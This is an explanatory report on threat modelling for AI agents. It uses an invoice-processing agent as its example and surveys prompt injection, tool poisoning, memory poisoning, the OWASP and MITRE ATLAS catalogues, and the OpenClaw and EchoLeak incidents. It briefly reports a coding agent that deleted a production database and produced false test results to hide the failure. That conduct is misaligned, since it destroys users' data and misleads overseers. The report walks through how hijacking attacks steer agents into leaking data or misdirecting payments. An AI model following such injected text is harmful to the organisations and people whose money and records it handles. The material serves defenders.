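# Threat modelling for AI agents: preventing, detecting and recovering from hijacked goals, abused tools and cascading failures

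## How an AI agent is modelled as a software actor

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step, acts through tools such as an email account or a database, and repeats this until it finishes a task. Threat modelling means studying a system's design for ways an attacker or a fault could cause harm, and deciding what to do about them. Security engineers have done this for ordinary software since about 1999. The same practice applies to an agent because it is a software actor, which means that, like a human user or a background service, it can start actions in a computer system under its own identity or a borrowed one. It differs from other software actors in that the text it reads can change what it does.

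In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that handles invoices is close to or beyond that limit, which makes it a useful example to model.

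### The agent loop

An agent runs in a loop. The software around the model, called the harness, combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has read so far into a block of text. The model processes this text and outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the harness as a natural point for monitoring and enforcement because every action passes through it.

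*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an agent's decision as a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step t, the agent selects an action aₜ given its internal state hₜ, its latest observation oₜ, the user's goal g and the constraints c. An outsider who can write part of oₜ, for instance by sending an email, can influence aₜ without changing the goal or the constraints. Because hₜ carries earlier observations forward, the email can also affect actions several steps later.

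Chen and colleagues also distinguish the action the model selects from the permission the system uses to carry it out. If the model requests a single invoice from a ledger, the database connection may run that request under an account that can read every invoice the company has received. A threat model has to record everything the account can access, because the next request could be much broader.

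Published component lists for agents run long, but four entries carry most of the weight in a threat model:

- **Inputs** are all the channels whose text reaches the model. They include the results that tools return, which designers easily forget.
- **Authority** is the set of tools the agent can call, together with the credentials (keys, tokens or accounts) behind them and the scope of each credential.
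- **Stored state** is the agent's memory, meaning information that it saves and reads again in later steps or sessions.
- **Links** are the other agents to which it passes work, from which it receives work, or with which it shares a data store.

Take an invoice agent in a company's accounts department. Its record looks like this.

| Part | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Instructions from the developer and accounts staff; supplier emails and their attachments; results of ledger queries; its own memory |
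| Authority | Query the ledger; send email from the accounts address; propose payments of up to 5,000 euros each |
| Stored state | Supplier details, including contacts and bank account numbers |
| Links | Hands approved invoices to a payment agent, which holds the bank credential and makes the transfer |

In this starting design, the invoice agent approves an invoice after comparing it with the ledger, and no person reviews the approval before the transfer. The payment agent returns only a status code. The only protective control is the 5,000-euro cap.

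### The four questions

*Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) sets out the four questions that organise most current practice. Their wording developed between 2006 and 2014, and Shostack defends the exact phrasing because rewording the questions tends to narrow the answers.

Teams often answer the question "What are we working on?" with a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: external entities (people or systems outside the team's control), processes, data stores, and the flows between them. For the invoice agent, suppliers, accounts staff and the bank are external entities. The two agents are processes, and the mailbox, ledger and supplier memory are data stores.

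The analyst then marks the trust boundaries on the diagram. arc42's *Threat Modeling*, a page from a software architecture reference, places one wherever privilege or trustworthiness changes. Incoming supplier email crosses a boundary because anyone with the address can write to it, and outgoing email crosses one too. Another boundary lies between the agent and the ledger, where a request gains the privileges of a database account, and another at the handover to the payment agent. Memory also needs a boundary, even though the agent itself writes and reads it, because much of its content came from suppliers.

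The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately open so that people without security training can answer it. Lists of known threats add structure. They include the agent catalogues from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems.

*What are we going to do about it?* A team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Elimination deserves more thought with agents than it usually gets, because removing a tool prevents every attack that ends with the agent using it. Mitigation means adding controls, which come in three kinds.

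Prevention stops a harmful action before it happens. For example, a policy check, which is ordinary code outside the model, can reject any payment proposal above 5,000 euros. Detection reveals an attack or fault during or after the event, such as through an alert when the agent emails an address that no supplier has used before. Recovery stops harm in progress and returns the system to a known good state. An operator might revoke the agent's credential and restore its supplier memory from last week's copy. Prevention matters more for actions that can't be undone, such as emailing the ledger, than for those that can, such as changing a memory file.

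Preventive controls also vary in strength. The Frontier Model Forum separates deterministic controls, such as limits on tool access, from probabilistic ones, such as a classifier that flags suspicious text. A spending limit enforced in code applies however persuasive a malicious email is. A classifier lowers the attacker's success rate but will miss some attacks.

The last of Shostack's four questions is "Did we do a good job?" The Threat Modeling Manifesto changed this to "a good enough job". Shostack accepts that the change helps beginners, but thinks it draws attention away from whether the practice improves over the years. With agents, the question has to be asked repeatedly, because each new tool or memory field changes the answer to the first question, "What are we working on?" In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an organisation reviews a procurement agent's permissions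 only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its outputs, and an attacker who takes over one minor tool in its workflow can then change contracts and approve payments.

### The confused deputy

The procurement scenario follows a pattern much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, was stored in a system directory and had permission to write files there so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

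Every check in this story worked. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence to write in the system directory. The compiler had no way to specify to the operating system which one a given request relied on. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file has no capability for that file to give.

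A confused deputy is a program induced to use its authority on behalf of a requester that has less. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) applies the term to an agent that has higher privileges than its user and cannot tell properly authorised requests from instructions an attacker has injected. The invoice agent is in this position with every supplier, because it reads suppliers' emails and can query the ledger and propose payments, which suppliers cannot do. Such misuse is also harder to detect because the logs record the resulting actions under a trusted identity.

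### Instructions and data in one channel

An agent receives its input as prose, not in reserved slots like the one Tymshare's compiler had for file names. A prompt injection is text that a model reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Parameterised queries solved this by keeping the user's input separate from the command, so the database never interprets that input as a command. A language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy", has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a word or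 fragment of a word, from all the text so far, and the developer's rules and the supplier's email are both part of that text. Developers can label the email as data or train the model to give it less weight. These measures make a successful attack less likely but do not create a boundary, and he thinks a complete fix may never come.

An attack does not have to look like a command. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) describes a hypothetical expense system that receives a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve an out-of-policy claim than to argue with an employee. Shostack expects the claim to go through if no other controls are in place. A filter that searches for typical attack phrases would not block the story.

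An analyst therefore cannot determine an agent's behaviour by reading its code. The source code of an ordinary invoice service shows which inputs lead to which database calls. The invoice agent's code shows the loop and the list of tools, but which tool the agent chooses after a particular email depends on the model's weights and everything else in its input. Even identical prompts can produce different actions. A cautious threat model assumes that any permitted tool call, with any permitted arguments, could follow any untrusted text. David C defines the impact as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

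He also passes on a design rule, from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. The rule is sound but awkward for the invoice agent, because a supplier has almost no privileges in the company's systems and the agent's whole job is to turn supplier emails into payments. Someone has to decide which parts of that job the agent can do with a supplier's privileges and which need a separate check.

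### From untrusted text to consequential action

The analyst finds where such checks matter by starting at each input an outsider can write and following the flows until money moves, information leaves the company or a lasting record changes. The invoice agent has six such paths.

1. **Email to payment.** A false invoice leads the agent to approve and propose a payment, and the payment agent transfers the money.
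2. **Email to ledger to email.** Text in a message or attachment leads the agent to look up confidential records and send them to an outside address.
3. **Email to email.** The agent sends a false message from the company's genuine accounts address, perhaps to a colleague who makes larger payments by hand. OWASP describes a close relative, in which a hijacked office assistant gives an employee the attacker's bank details in place of a vendor's and the employee makes the transfer.
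4. **Email to memory to a later action.** The agent saves a changed bank account number. Weeks later a genuine invoice arrives, and the money goes to the wrong account. Other planted text could steer a later ledger query or email in the same way.
5. **Ledger to any action.** Ledger entries contain descriptions that suppliers wrote. A query brings this text back into the model's input, through a source that looks internal.
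6. **Email to handover to payment agent.** Free text in an approved invoice reaches the payment agent's model and influences how it uses the bank credential.

Path 2 requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta", and some advise that no agent should have all three. Following this advice would close path 2 but leave path 1 open, because a fraudulent payment requires no private data and no outgoing message.

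### STRIDE and attacks built from legitimate steps

STRIDE is the best-known checklist for the question of what can go wrong. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s, and its letters stand for six kinds of threat:

- spoofing, or posing as someone else
- tampering, or changing data without permission
- repudiation, or denying an action that no record can prove
- information disclosure
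- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining powers one should not have

Analysts commonly go through a diagram element by element and ask which of the six apply to each.

Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, draws on his own security reviews to argue that this routine can pass an agent that is wide open to attack. In his example, every component of a company assistant passes: mailbox access requires authentication, the retrieval step filters documents, only authorised staff can change the model's instructions, and the tools are on an approved list with permission checks. Yet EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot that required no click from the victim, let attackers exploit this kind of system by moving it through a series of legitimate states. Narajala and Narayan (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, had already warned that individually safe actions can together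 escalate privilege or bypass a safeguard. Schneider adds that none of the six STRIDE categories prompts an analyst to ask whether an attacker's text could persist in memory and shape a decision in a later session.

In *PHANTOM-B*, by contrast, Shostack argues that STRIDE applies to the entire system and that data flow diagrams need no extension to cover language models or their tools. For the model itself, he adds a second list of eight threats to consider, including prompt injection and over-reliance.

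The two positions differ less than they seem to, since Schneider himself says that the problem shows up once the analyst applies STRIDE to the attack path. In Path 2, the mailbox, the ledger query and the outgoing email are each in order when examined separately. Applying the same six categories to the whole flow from supplier to supplier reveals information disclosure, because ledger data reaches someone who could not have queried it. It also reveals elevation of privilege, because a supplier can use the company's database account through the text they send. *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, argues that agents are hard to model because they have no fixed role and act as user, service and data pipeline at once. This makes element-by-element analysis difficult, because the usual STRIDE tables assign threats by type of element. An analyst who draws an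 agent as a plain process will therefore consider only some of the relevant threats.

There is little measured evidence on how well threat modelling methods work for AI systems. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three published methods to a small company's system that reads customer emails and writes market reports. The system has 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows. The paper compared the results with OWASP's ten leading risks for language model applications. The STRIDE-based method did not identify prompt injection, while the other two identified it in all four processes analysed. None of the three identified excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires.

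This is only one case study, and the lack of a match for prompt injection is partly due to scoring. The STRIDE-based method does list "evasion" attacks, in which outsiders manipulate inputs to alter the model's behaviour, but the researchers chose not to count unclear matches. They also did not test STRIDE on whole attack paths, so the result does not refute Shostack's position. The gap on excessive agency is harder to discount, because all three methods were designed for AI systems, yet none covered how much authority the system held. A written record of each agent's tools and credentials prompts the analyst to consider that authority from the start.

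In his 2024 paper, Shostack cautions that security specialists who worry about threats between components tend to study ever larger systems, and that the team can act on less and less of what they find. Path analysis stays manageable when it is confined to paths that begin with untrusted text and end in a consequential action. The invoice agent has six such paths. An agent with forty tools and an open web browser would have far more, which its designers might take as a reason to split it up.

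### Blast radius

Paths show how an attack could proceed, but to compare designs, an analyst also needs to measure how bad the outcome could be. An agent's blast radius is everything that could be harmed if an attacker controlled that agent. The analyst can compute it as a reachable set.

Write P(a) for the actions that agent a has permission to take. Draw an arrow from a to another agent b if a can delegate work to b, or if a can write anything that b reads, such as a message, a shared document or a memory entry. Let R(a) be the set containing a and every agent that one can reach from a by following arrows, through any number of steps. The blast radius is then

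B(a) = the union of P(b) over all agents b in R(a).

The arrows for writing matter as much as those for delegation, because an agent may follow text it reads even if nobody meant it as a request. The Australian Signals Directorate says that an attacker who takes over one agent can also harm any agent that trusts it completely, and other agents beyond those.

B(a) is an upper bound because it assumes that control of one agent brings full control of the next. This is pessimistic where ordinary code checks each field of a handover. B(a) also does not measure likelihood. Attackers can combine the actions in the set, so the actions have to be assessed in combination. For example, "query the ledger" and "send email" do more damage together than either does alone.

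For the invoice agent, P contains ledger queries, email to any address, payment proposals of up to 5,000 euros and changes to supplier memory. The cap applies to each proposal, so twenty proposals of 4,900 euros come to 98,000 euros. One arrow leads to the payment agent, so the blast radius also includes every transfer that the bank credential allows. If the company set a limit only in the invoice agent's proposal tool and not on the bank credential, the blast radius includes the whole account. The blast radius can also grow without any change to the invoice agent. If a colleague lets a purchasing agent read the same supplier memory, the blast radius expands to include every order that the purchasing agent can place.

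## How OWASP and MITRE ATLAS classify threats to agents

One team found the invoice agent's six paths by studying its own diagram. Published catalogues can help a team find threats it didn't think of. OWASP has two lists of threats to agents, and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs the ATLAS knowledge base. OWASP groups threats mainly by the feature of the agent that makes them possible, such as its memory or its tools, while MITRE groups them by what the attacker wants to achieve at each stage of an attack.

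### OWASP's seventeen threats

Version 1.1 of *Agentic AI*, from December 2025, lists seventeen threats, numbered T1 to T17. OWASP groups them under six questions about the agent and calls these questions a decision path. If the answer to a question is yes, the analyst considers the threats under it.

| Question about the agent | Threats to consider |
|---|---|
| Does it decide its own steps? | T6 intent breaking and goal manipulation; T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviours; T8 repudiation and untraceability |
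| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 memory poisoning; T5 cascading hallucination attacks |
| Does it act through tools or other systems? | T2 tool misuse; T3 privilege compromise; T4 resource overload; T11 unexpected code execution; T16 insecure inter-agent protocol abuse; T17 supply chain compromise |
| Does it rely on authentication? | T9 identity spoofing and impersonation |
| Does it need people in order to work? | T10 overwhelming the human in the loop; T15 human manipulation |
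| Does it work with other agents? | T12 agent communication poisoning; T13 rogue agents; T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems |

For the invoice agent, five of the answers are clearly yes, but the question about people is harder. T10, in which an attacker overwhelms a human reviewer, does not apply because nobody reviews the agent's approvals. T15 does apply, because colleagues act on the agent's emails. Adding a human approver would be a sensible control, but T10 would then apply too. The decision path therefore rules out very little for this agent. It would save more work with a simpler program, such as an assistant that has no memory and works alone.

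The threats also overlap. For example, text in a supplier's email might make an agent send messages its user never asked for, and OWASP lists roughly this kind of scenario under T2, T6 and T9. A product that a vendor says "covers twelve of the seventeen threats" may therefore cover far fewer than twelve distinct attacks.

OWASP puts some incidents in odd categories. Its supply chain compromise category includes one in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure. Nobody had tampered with a component, and OWASP itself blames poor separation between the test and production systems, along with tools that ran without a sandbox (an isolated environment).

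The list leaves out general weaknesses in web applications and language models, which OWASP covers in other guides. A flaw in the ledger's login page would not appear under any T-number, although an attacker could use it to reach the same records.

### Six playbooks and their labels

OWASP groups its countermeasures into six playbooks, one for each question. Every playbook has a proactive, a reactive and a detective step, which OWASP explains as prevention, response and monitoring. Some measures don't fit their labels, so an incident plan built only from the reactive steps would include measures that aren't responses and leave out some that are. The reactive step for tools includes spotting an agent that calls the same tool unusually often, which is detection, and asking for a user's approval before a financial action, which is prevention. OWASP puts automatic suspension of a process that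 uses too many resources under the detective step, although it is a response.

Sorting a few entries by what they do, and when, gives a different picture:

| Playbook entry | OWASP's label | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor whether the agent's behaviour fits its role (playbook 1) | Proactive | Detection |
| Restore memory to an earlier, validated state (playbook 2) | Reactive | Recovery |
| Stop the agent from basing decisions on low-trust inputs (playbook 2) | Detective | Prevention |
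| Flag unusually frequent calls to one tool (playbook 3) | Reactive | Detection |
| Require user approval for financial actions (playbook 3) | Reactive | Prevention |
| Suspend processes that exceed a resource limit (playbook 3) | Detective | Recovery |
| End elevated permissions after a set time (playbook 4) | Reactive | Prevention |
| Isolate agents that produce suspicious protocol traffic (playbook 4) | Detective | Recovery |
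| Revoke the privileges of a suspicious agent (playbook 6) | Reactive | Recovery |

The playbooks cover recovery less than prevention or detection. Of their roughly 105 main entries, including a few repeats, only eight concern recovery. Five of those stop an agent by suspending it, isolating it, disabling it or revoking its privileges. The other three restore memory through rollback, snapshots or version control. None covers the effects of actions the agent has already taken in other systems. If someone planted a false bank account number in the invoice agent's memory, the playbooks would help staff cut the agent off and restore the supplier's details. Their entries on logging would help staff find the misdirected payments, but the playbooks don't cover getting the money back.

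OWASP gives no test results for any of the entries, so readers have to judge the strength of each control from other evidence. The same playbooks include both strict limits on which tools an agent can call, which ordinary code can enforce, and "agent trust scoring", which can't work until someone invents a reliable score.

### The Top 10 and least agency

OWASP (2025) published a shorter list, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 people. Its entries have ASI numbers, after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative:

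- ASI01: hijacking of an agent's goal
- ASI02: misuse and exploitation of tools
- ASI03: abuse of identities and privileges
- ASI04: weaknesses in an agent's supply chain
- ASI05: unexpected code execution
- ASI06: poisoning of memory and context
- ASI07: insecure communication between agents
- ASI08: cascading failures
- ASI09: exploitation of people's trust in agents
- ASI10: rogue agents

Much of the Top 10 is the longer list with fewer headings, but it treats cascades differently. T5 covers false information that a model generates and later steps or other agents reinforce. ASI08 is broader and covers any single fault that spreads between agents, whether it began as a false statement, a malicious input or a broken tool. Untraceability (T8) and resource overload (T4) no longer have separate entries, so a team that works only from the Top 10 could easily overlook logging.

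The Top 10 also introduces a principle called least agency. The older principle of least privilege limits a program to the permissions its task requires. Least agency also limits autonomy, so designers should let a model choose the next step only where the task requires it. Unneeded autonomy gives an attacker more opportunities to cause harm without benefiting the user.

In the invoice agent, a model is useful for reading invoices because every supplier lays them out differently, but comparing the amount and bank account number with the company's records doesn't need one. If ordinary code makes that comparison every time, a hijacked model can still misread an invoice but can't skip the check. The principle also addresses excessive agency, which all three methods missed in the case study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues.

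### How ATLAS is organised

ATLAS follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older knowledge base of attacks on ordinary computer networks, and many ATLAS entries link to an ATT&CK equivalent. It has four main kinds of record. A tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and may have narrower sub-techniques. A mitigation is a countermeasure, and a case study breaks down a real incident or research exercise into the techniques involved.

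Each technique also has a maturity level, which records the strength of the evidence that it works. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define three:

- **Feasible** means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated** means that it has worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized** means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

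MITRE began the collection in October 2020, when the main concern was attacks on models that classify images or detect malware. Version 5.0.0, which MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) data file dates to 30 September 2025, added fifteen agent-related techniques and sub-techniques. They include context poisoning, changes to an agent's configuration, and theft of data through an agent's tools. MITRE developed the agent material with the security company Zenity. In the same version, it renamed an older entry, "LLM Plugin Compromise", to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". MITRE counted 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in that version.

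MITRE added a sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, in late October 2025. It covers attackers who use one system to reach others, and MITRE notes that agents are attractive targets because they commonly have more permissions than an ordinary user account. In November, it added techniques for harvesting credentials through an agent's tools and for using those tools to destroy data.

Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. They say one project helped develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. The project's latest phase ended with the April 2026 update. Because ATLAS changes so often, a team that cites its identifiers in a threat model should note which release it used.

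In the July 2026 release, MITRE divides the poisoning of an agent's tools (AML.T0110) into three sub-techniques. An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads even if a person never sees it. An attacker can alter the tool's code, as in an email tool that works normally but secretly copies every message to someone else. An attacker can also make the tool return results that steer the model's next step. MITRE rates the first as Demonstrated, the second as Realized and the third as Feasible. The three need different controls. Inspecting descriptions would miss the altered email tool, because the attack is in its code and doesn't depend on the model following any instruction.

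A technique's maturity rating is easy to mistake for its likelihood. In February 2026, MITRE rated data destruction through an agent's tools as Demonstrated, and by July MITRE had changed it to Realized. A defender who ignored everything below Realized in February would have left that technique out. The rating is more useful for deciding which techniques to deal with first than for deciding which to ignore.

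Coverage counts also require caution. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense studied 144 detection rules for Windows and warned that mapping rules to ATT&CK techniques does not by itself show their depth or quality. Likewise, a spreadsheet that links every ATLAS technique to some control does not by itself show the depth or quality of those controls.

### From incidents to chokepoints: OpenClaw

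OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people connect to their own files, accounts and messages. In early 2026, security researchers reported several ways to take it over. MITRE (2026) analysed four of them in a report dated 9 February, six days after the latest case.

- **25 January.** A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected services from a configuration file, and gained full control of the agent's container (an isolated software environment) through the chat interface.
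- **26 January.** Researchers shared a poisoned "skill", an add-on package for the agent, as a demonstration. A hidden prompt in it led to code running on the user's system. By exploiting flaws in the registry, they also made the skill look trustworthy, with more than 4,000 downloads in an hour.
- **1 February.** A researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could compromise the whole computer. The attack reached the agent's settings through a web flaw, after which an attacker could turn off user confirmation and run commands outside the sandbox.
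- **3 February.** Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page whose text tricked the agent into running a script. The script planted instructions in the agent's future prompts, so that an attacker could keep sending it commands.

MITRE broke each case down into techniques and combined them in a single graph. Three kinds of technique stood out: direct and indirect prompt injection, invoking the agent's tools, and changing its configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the techniques that attackers rely on "chokepoint techniques". A control at a chokepoint can interrupt several attacks, including some that nobody has tried yet.

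The cases also show the limits of guarding only one route of attack. As MITRE summarises it, the one-click attack worked through a web flaw and the agent's settings, so even a perfect filter for injected prompts would not have stopped it. MITRE named configuration changes as one of the most common techniques, but listed the mitigations for them as "still under investigation". An obvious precaution is to keep security settings where the agent can't write to them.

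These four cases are good evidence that the routes work, but much weaker evidence of how often criminals use them. The sample is small and covers one product, and all four cases came from researchers, who choose targets that make a point.

MITRE's table for OpenClaw also lists no way to restore a compromised agent to a known good state. Of its ten different mitigations, nine mainly prevent attacks, for example by restricting tool calls on untrusted data or requiring human approval, and the other is logging.

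The same method works on a design that nobody has attacked. Here are two of the invoice agent's paths in ATLAS terms:

| Stage | Path 2: ledger data leaves by email | Path 4: false bank details enter memory |
|---|---|---|
| Text gets in | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | The same |
| The model follows it | Indirect Prompt Injection (AML.T0051.001) | The same |
| The attack develops | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (AML.T0085.001) | Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) |
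| Harm occurs | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) |

Both paths start in the same way and end with a tool call. A control at the start that looks for instructions could miss path 1, in which a false invoice leads to a payment, because the invoice may be a convincing fake with no instruction in it. Checks on the tool call apply to all three paths, which is a strong reason to put the firmest controls there.

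Some agents block certain tools while untrusted text is in the current turn of a conversation. MITRE ATLAS lists a technique for evading this control (AML.T0094), in which an attacker injects instructions for the model to wait for a later event before acting. Checking every tool call, whatever the agent has just read, avoids this gap.

### What MAESTRO's layers add

MAESTRO is a threat modelling method that the security researcher Ken Huang published in 2025 through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The analyst looks for threats in each layer, then for attacks that cross between layers.

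OWASP describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE and recommends that practitioners consider it. It did not base its own list on MAESTRO, partly because a formal method can put newcomers off and partly because MAESTRO covers traditional machine learning and application threats as well as those specific to agents.

The layers mainly add this wider scope. Applying them to the invoice agent would raise questions about the server it runs on, the supplier of its model and the system that stores its logs, none of which appeared in the list of six paths. An attacker who controls the server doesn't need to write a persuasive email. The layers are less useful for tracing an attack from start to finish, because a single attack can cross several of them, as path 4 does with the data, the framework and the wider ecosystem.

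### Five clusters

Defenders need to group threats by mechanism, because threats with the same mechanism can share controls. The table below sorts the OWASP entries into five such groups and adds the closest ATLAS techniques.

| Cluster | OWASP threats | OWASP Top 10 | Main ATLAS techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | T6 | ASI01 | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051); Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) |
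| Tool abuse | T2, T4, T11, T17 | ASI02, ASI04, ASI05 | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053); Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086); Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101); AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) |
| Credential abuse | T3, T9 | ASI03 | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083); Use Alternate Authentication Material (AML.T0091); AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) |
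| Memory poisoning | T1 | ASI06 | AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080); Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) |
| Cascades | T5, T12, T13, T14, T16 | ASI07, ASI08, ASI10 | No dedicated technique |

Real attacks span several of these rows. The HiddenLayer demonstration began as goal hijacking, then used a tool and ended with instructions that persisted. The clusters show which controls could have interrupted it at each stage.

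ATLAS has no technique specifically for cascades. Most of its agent techniques fall between AML.T0080 and AML.T0115, and in the July 2026 release none of these describes a fault or attack that grows as it spreads between agents. The closest match is an older technique, LLM Prompt Self-Replication (AML.T0061), in which an injected prompt makes a model copy the prompt into its output so that other models read it. The Lateral Movement tactic also covers an attacker's progress from one system to the next. The gap is probably because ATLAS records what adversaries do, whereas a cascade can start with an honest mistake and depends on how the agents are connected.

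Four of OWASP's threats, and ASI09 from the Top 10, are outside the clusters. Untraceability (T8) and an overwhelmed reviewer (T10) are failures of controls, and they matter wherever a defence depends on logs or human approval. Human manipulation (T15), which ASI09 largely repeats, often follows a hijack, as when the agent gives a colleague the wrong bank details. Misaligned behaviour (T7) can arise without an attacker, so filtering supplier emails won't prevent it.

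## Goal hijacking: when text the agent reads changes its task

Goal hijacking is an attack that makes an agent pursue the attacker's task instead of the user's. Attackers usually do this through indirect prompt injection, which only requires them to place text where the agent will read it. They need no access to the agent or its user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of one email, sent to a thousand inboxes, that could compromise every agent that summarises it.

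### From a supplier's email to a harmful action

Suppose someone in accounts asks the invoice agent to process the morning's invoices, and an attacker wrote one of the emails it reads. A hijack that ends in a data leak then takes five steps.

1. **The text enters the input.** The harness adds the email to the model's input, after the developer's instructions and the staff member's request.
2. **The model treats the text as an instruction.** Nothing in the input enforces a difference in authority between the email and the staff member's request.
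3. **The plan changes.** The model outputs a tool call that serves the attacker, such as a ledger query that the invoice doesn't require.
4. **The harness runs the call.** The query succeeds because the company's database account has permission to read the records.
5. **The data leaves.** The records are now in the model's input next to the attacker's text, and the next tool call emails them to an outside address.

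The agent may still process the invoices afterwards, so staff may notice nothing. The attacker's text also stays in the input, where it can influence every later action in the session.

A convincing fake invoice involves no hijack, so defences against injected instructions don't stop it.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak this material by sending an employee one email. The flaw became known as EchoLeak and is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. The leak happened when the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email while looking for an answer. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

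Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim Security's account. It crossed four boundaries:

| Boundary | Control in place | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email to Copilot | A classifier that flags injected instructions | The text resembled an ordinary request to a human reader |
| Outside text to internal files | No firm separation | Copilot processed the outsider's email together with confidential documents |
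| Copilot's answer to the chat window | A filter that removes outside links | The filter missed one way of writing a link |
| Chat window to the internet | A list of approved domains | An approved Microsoft service fetched outside addresses on request |

The chat window automatically loaded an image whose address contained the confidential data, which sent the data to the attacker. The approved Microsoft service was itself a confused deputy, because it used its trusted position to pass on a request that the browser would have blocked.

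Microsoft started repairs in the spring and deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had to do nothing. When the details became public on 11 June, Microsoft knew of no attack on its customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, the changes included removing some kinds of link and embedded images from incoming external content. Removing links closes a known route. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's reach in some contexts. This restores the missing boundary, but Copilot will then miss some emails that matter.

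*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection being used to steal data from a production system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier attack on Copilot from February 2024, also delivered by email, in which Copilot collected data from the inbox and put it into a link. The user had to click for that attack to work, which EchoLeak did not require.

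### Ranking instructions and filtering inputs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by whether they act inside the model, on its input, or in the software around it.

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source. They show it examples in which a document or web page contradicts the developer or the user, and reward it for following the source with more authority. This is the cheapest defence for a company that buys its model, because the agent needs no changes. But the ranking is a learned tendency, so an unusual email can still defeat it. It also helps only when instructions conflict, so it offers no protection against a supplier's message that its bank details have changed, which contradicts nothing the accounts staff said.

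Input filters change what the model reads rather than the model itself. One approach uses a separate model to delete suspected instructions from a document before the agent sees it. Others rewrite or mask suspicious passages, repeat the user's task after the untrusted text, or mark that text to make its origin clear. Business email is especially hard to filter because it is full of legitimate instructions. Suppliers ask customers to pay by a certain date, quote a reference or write to a new contact. A filter has to distinguish requests meant for people from those that would redirect the agent. The EchoLeak email passed Microsoft's classifier because it looked like a request meant for a person.

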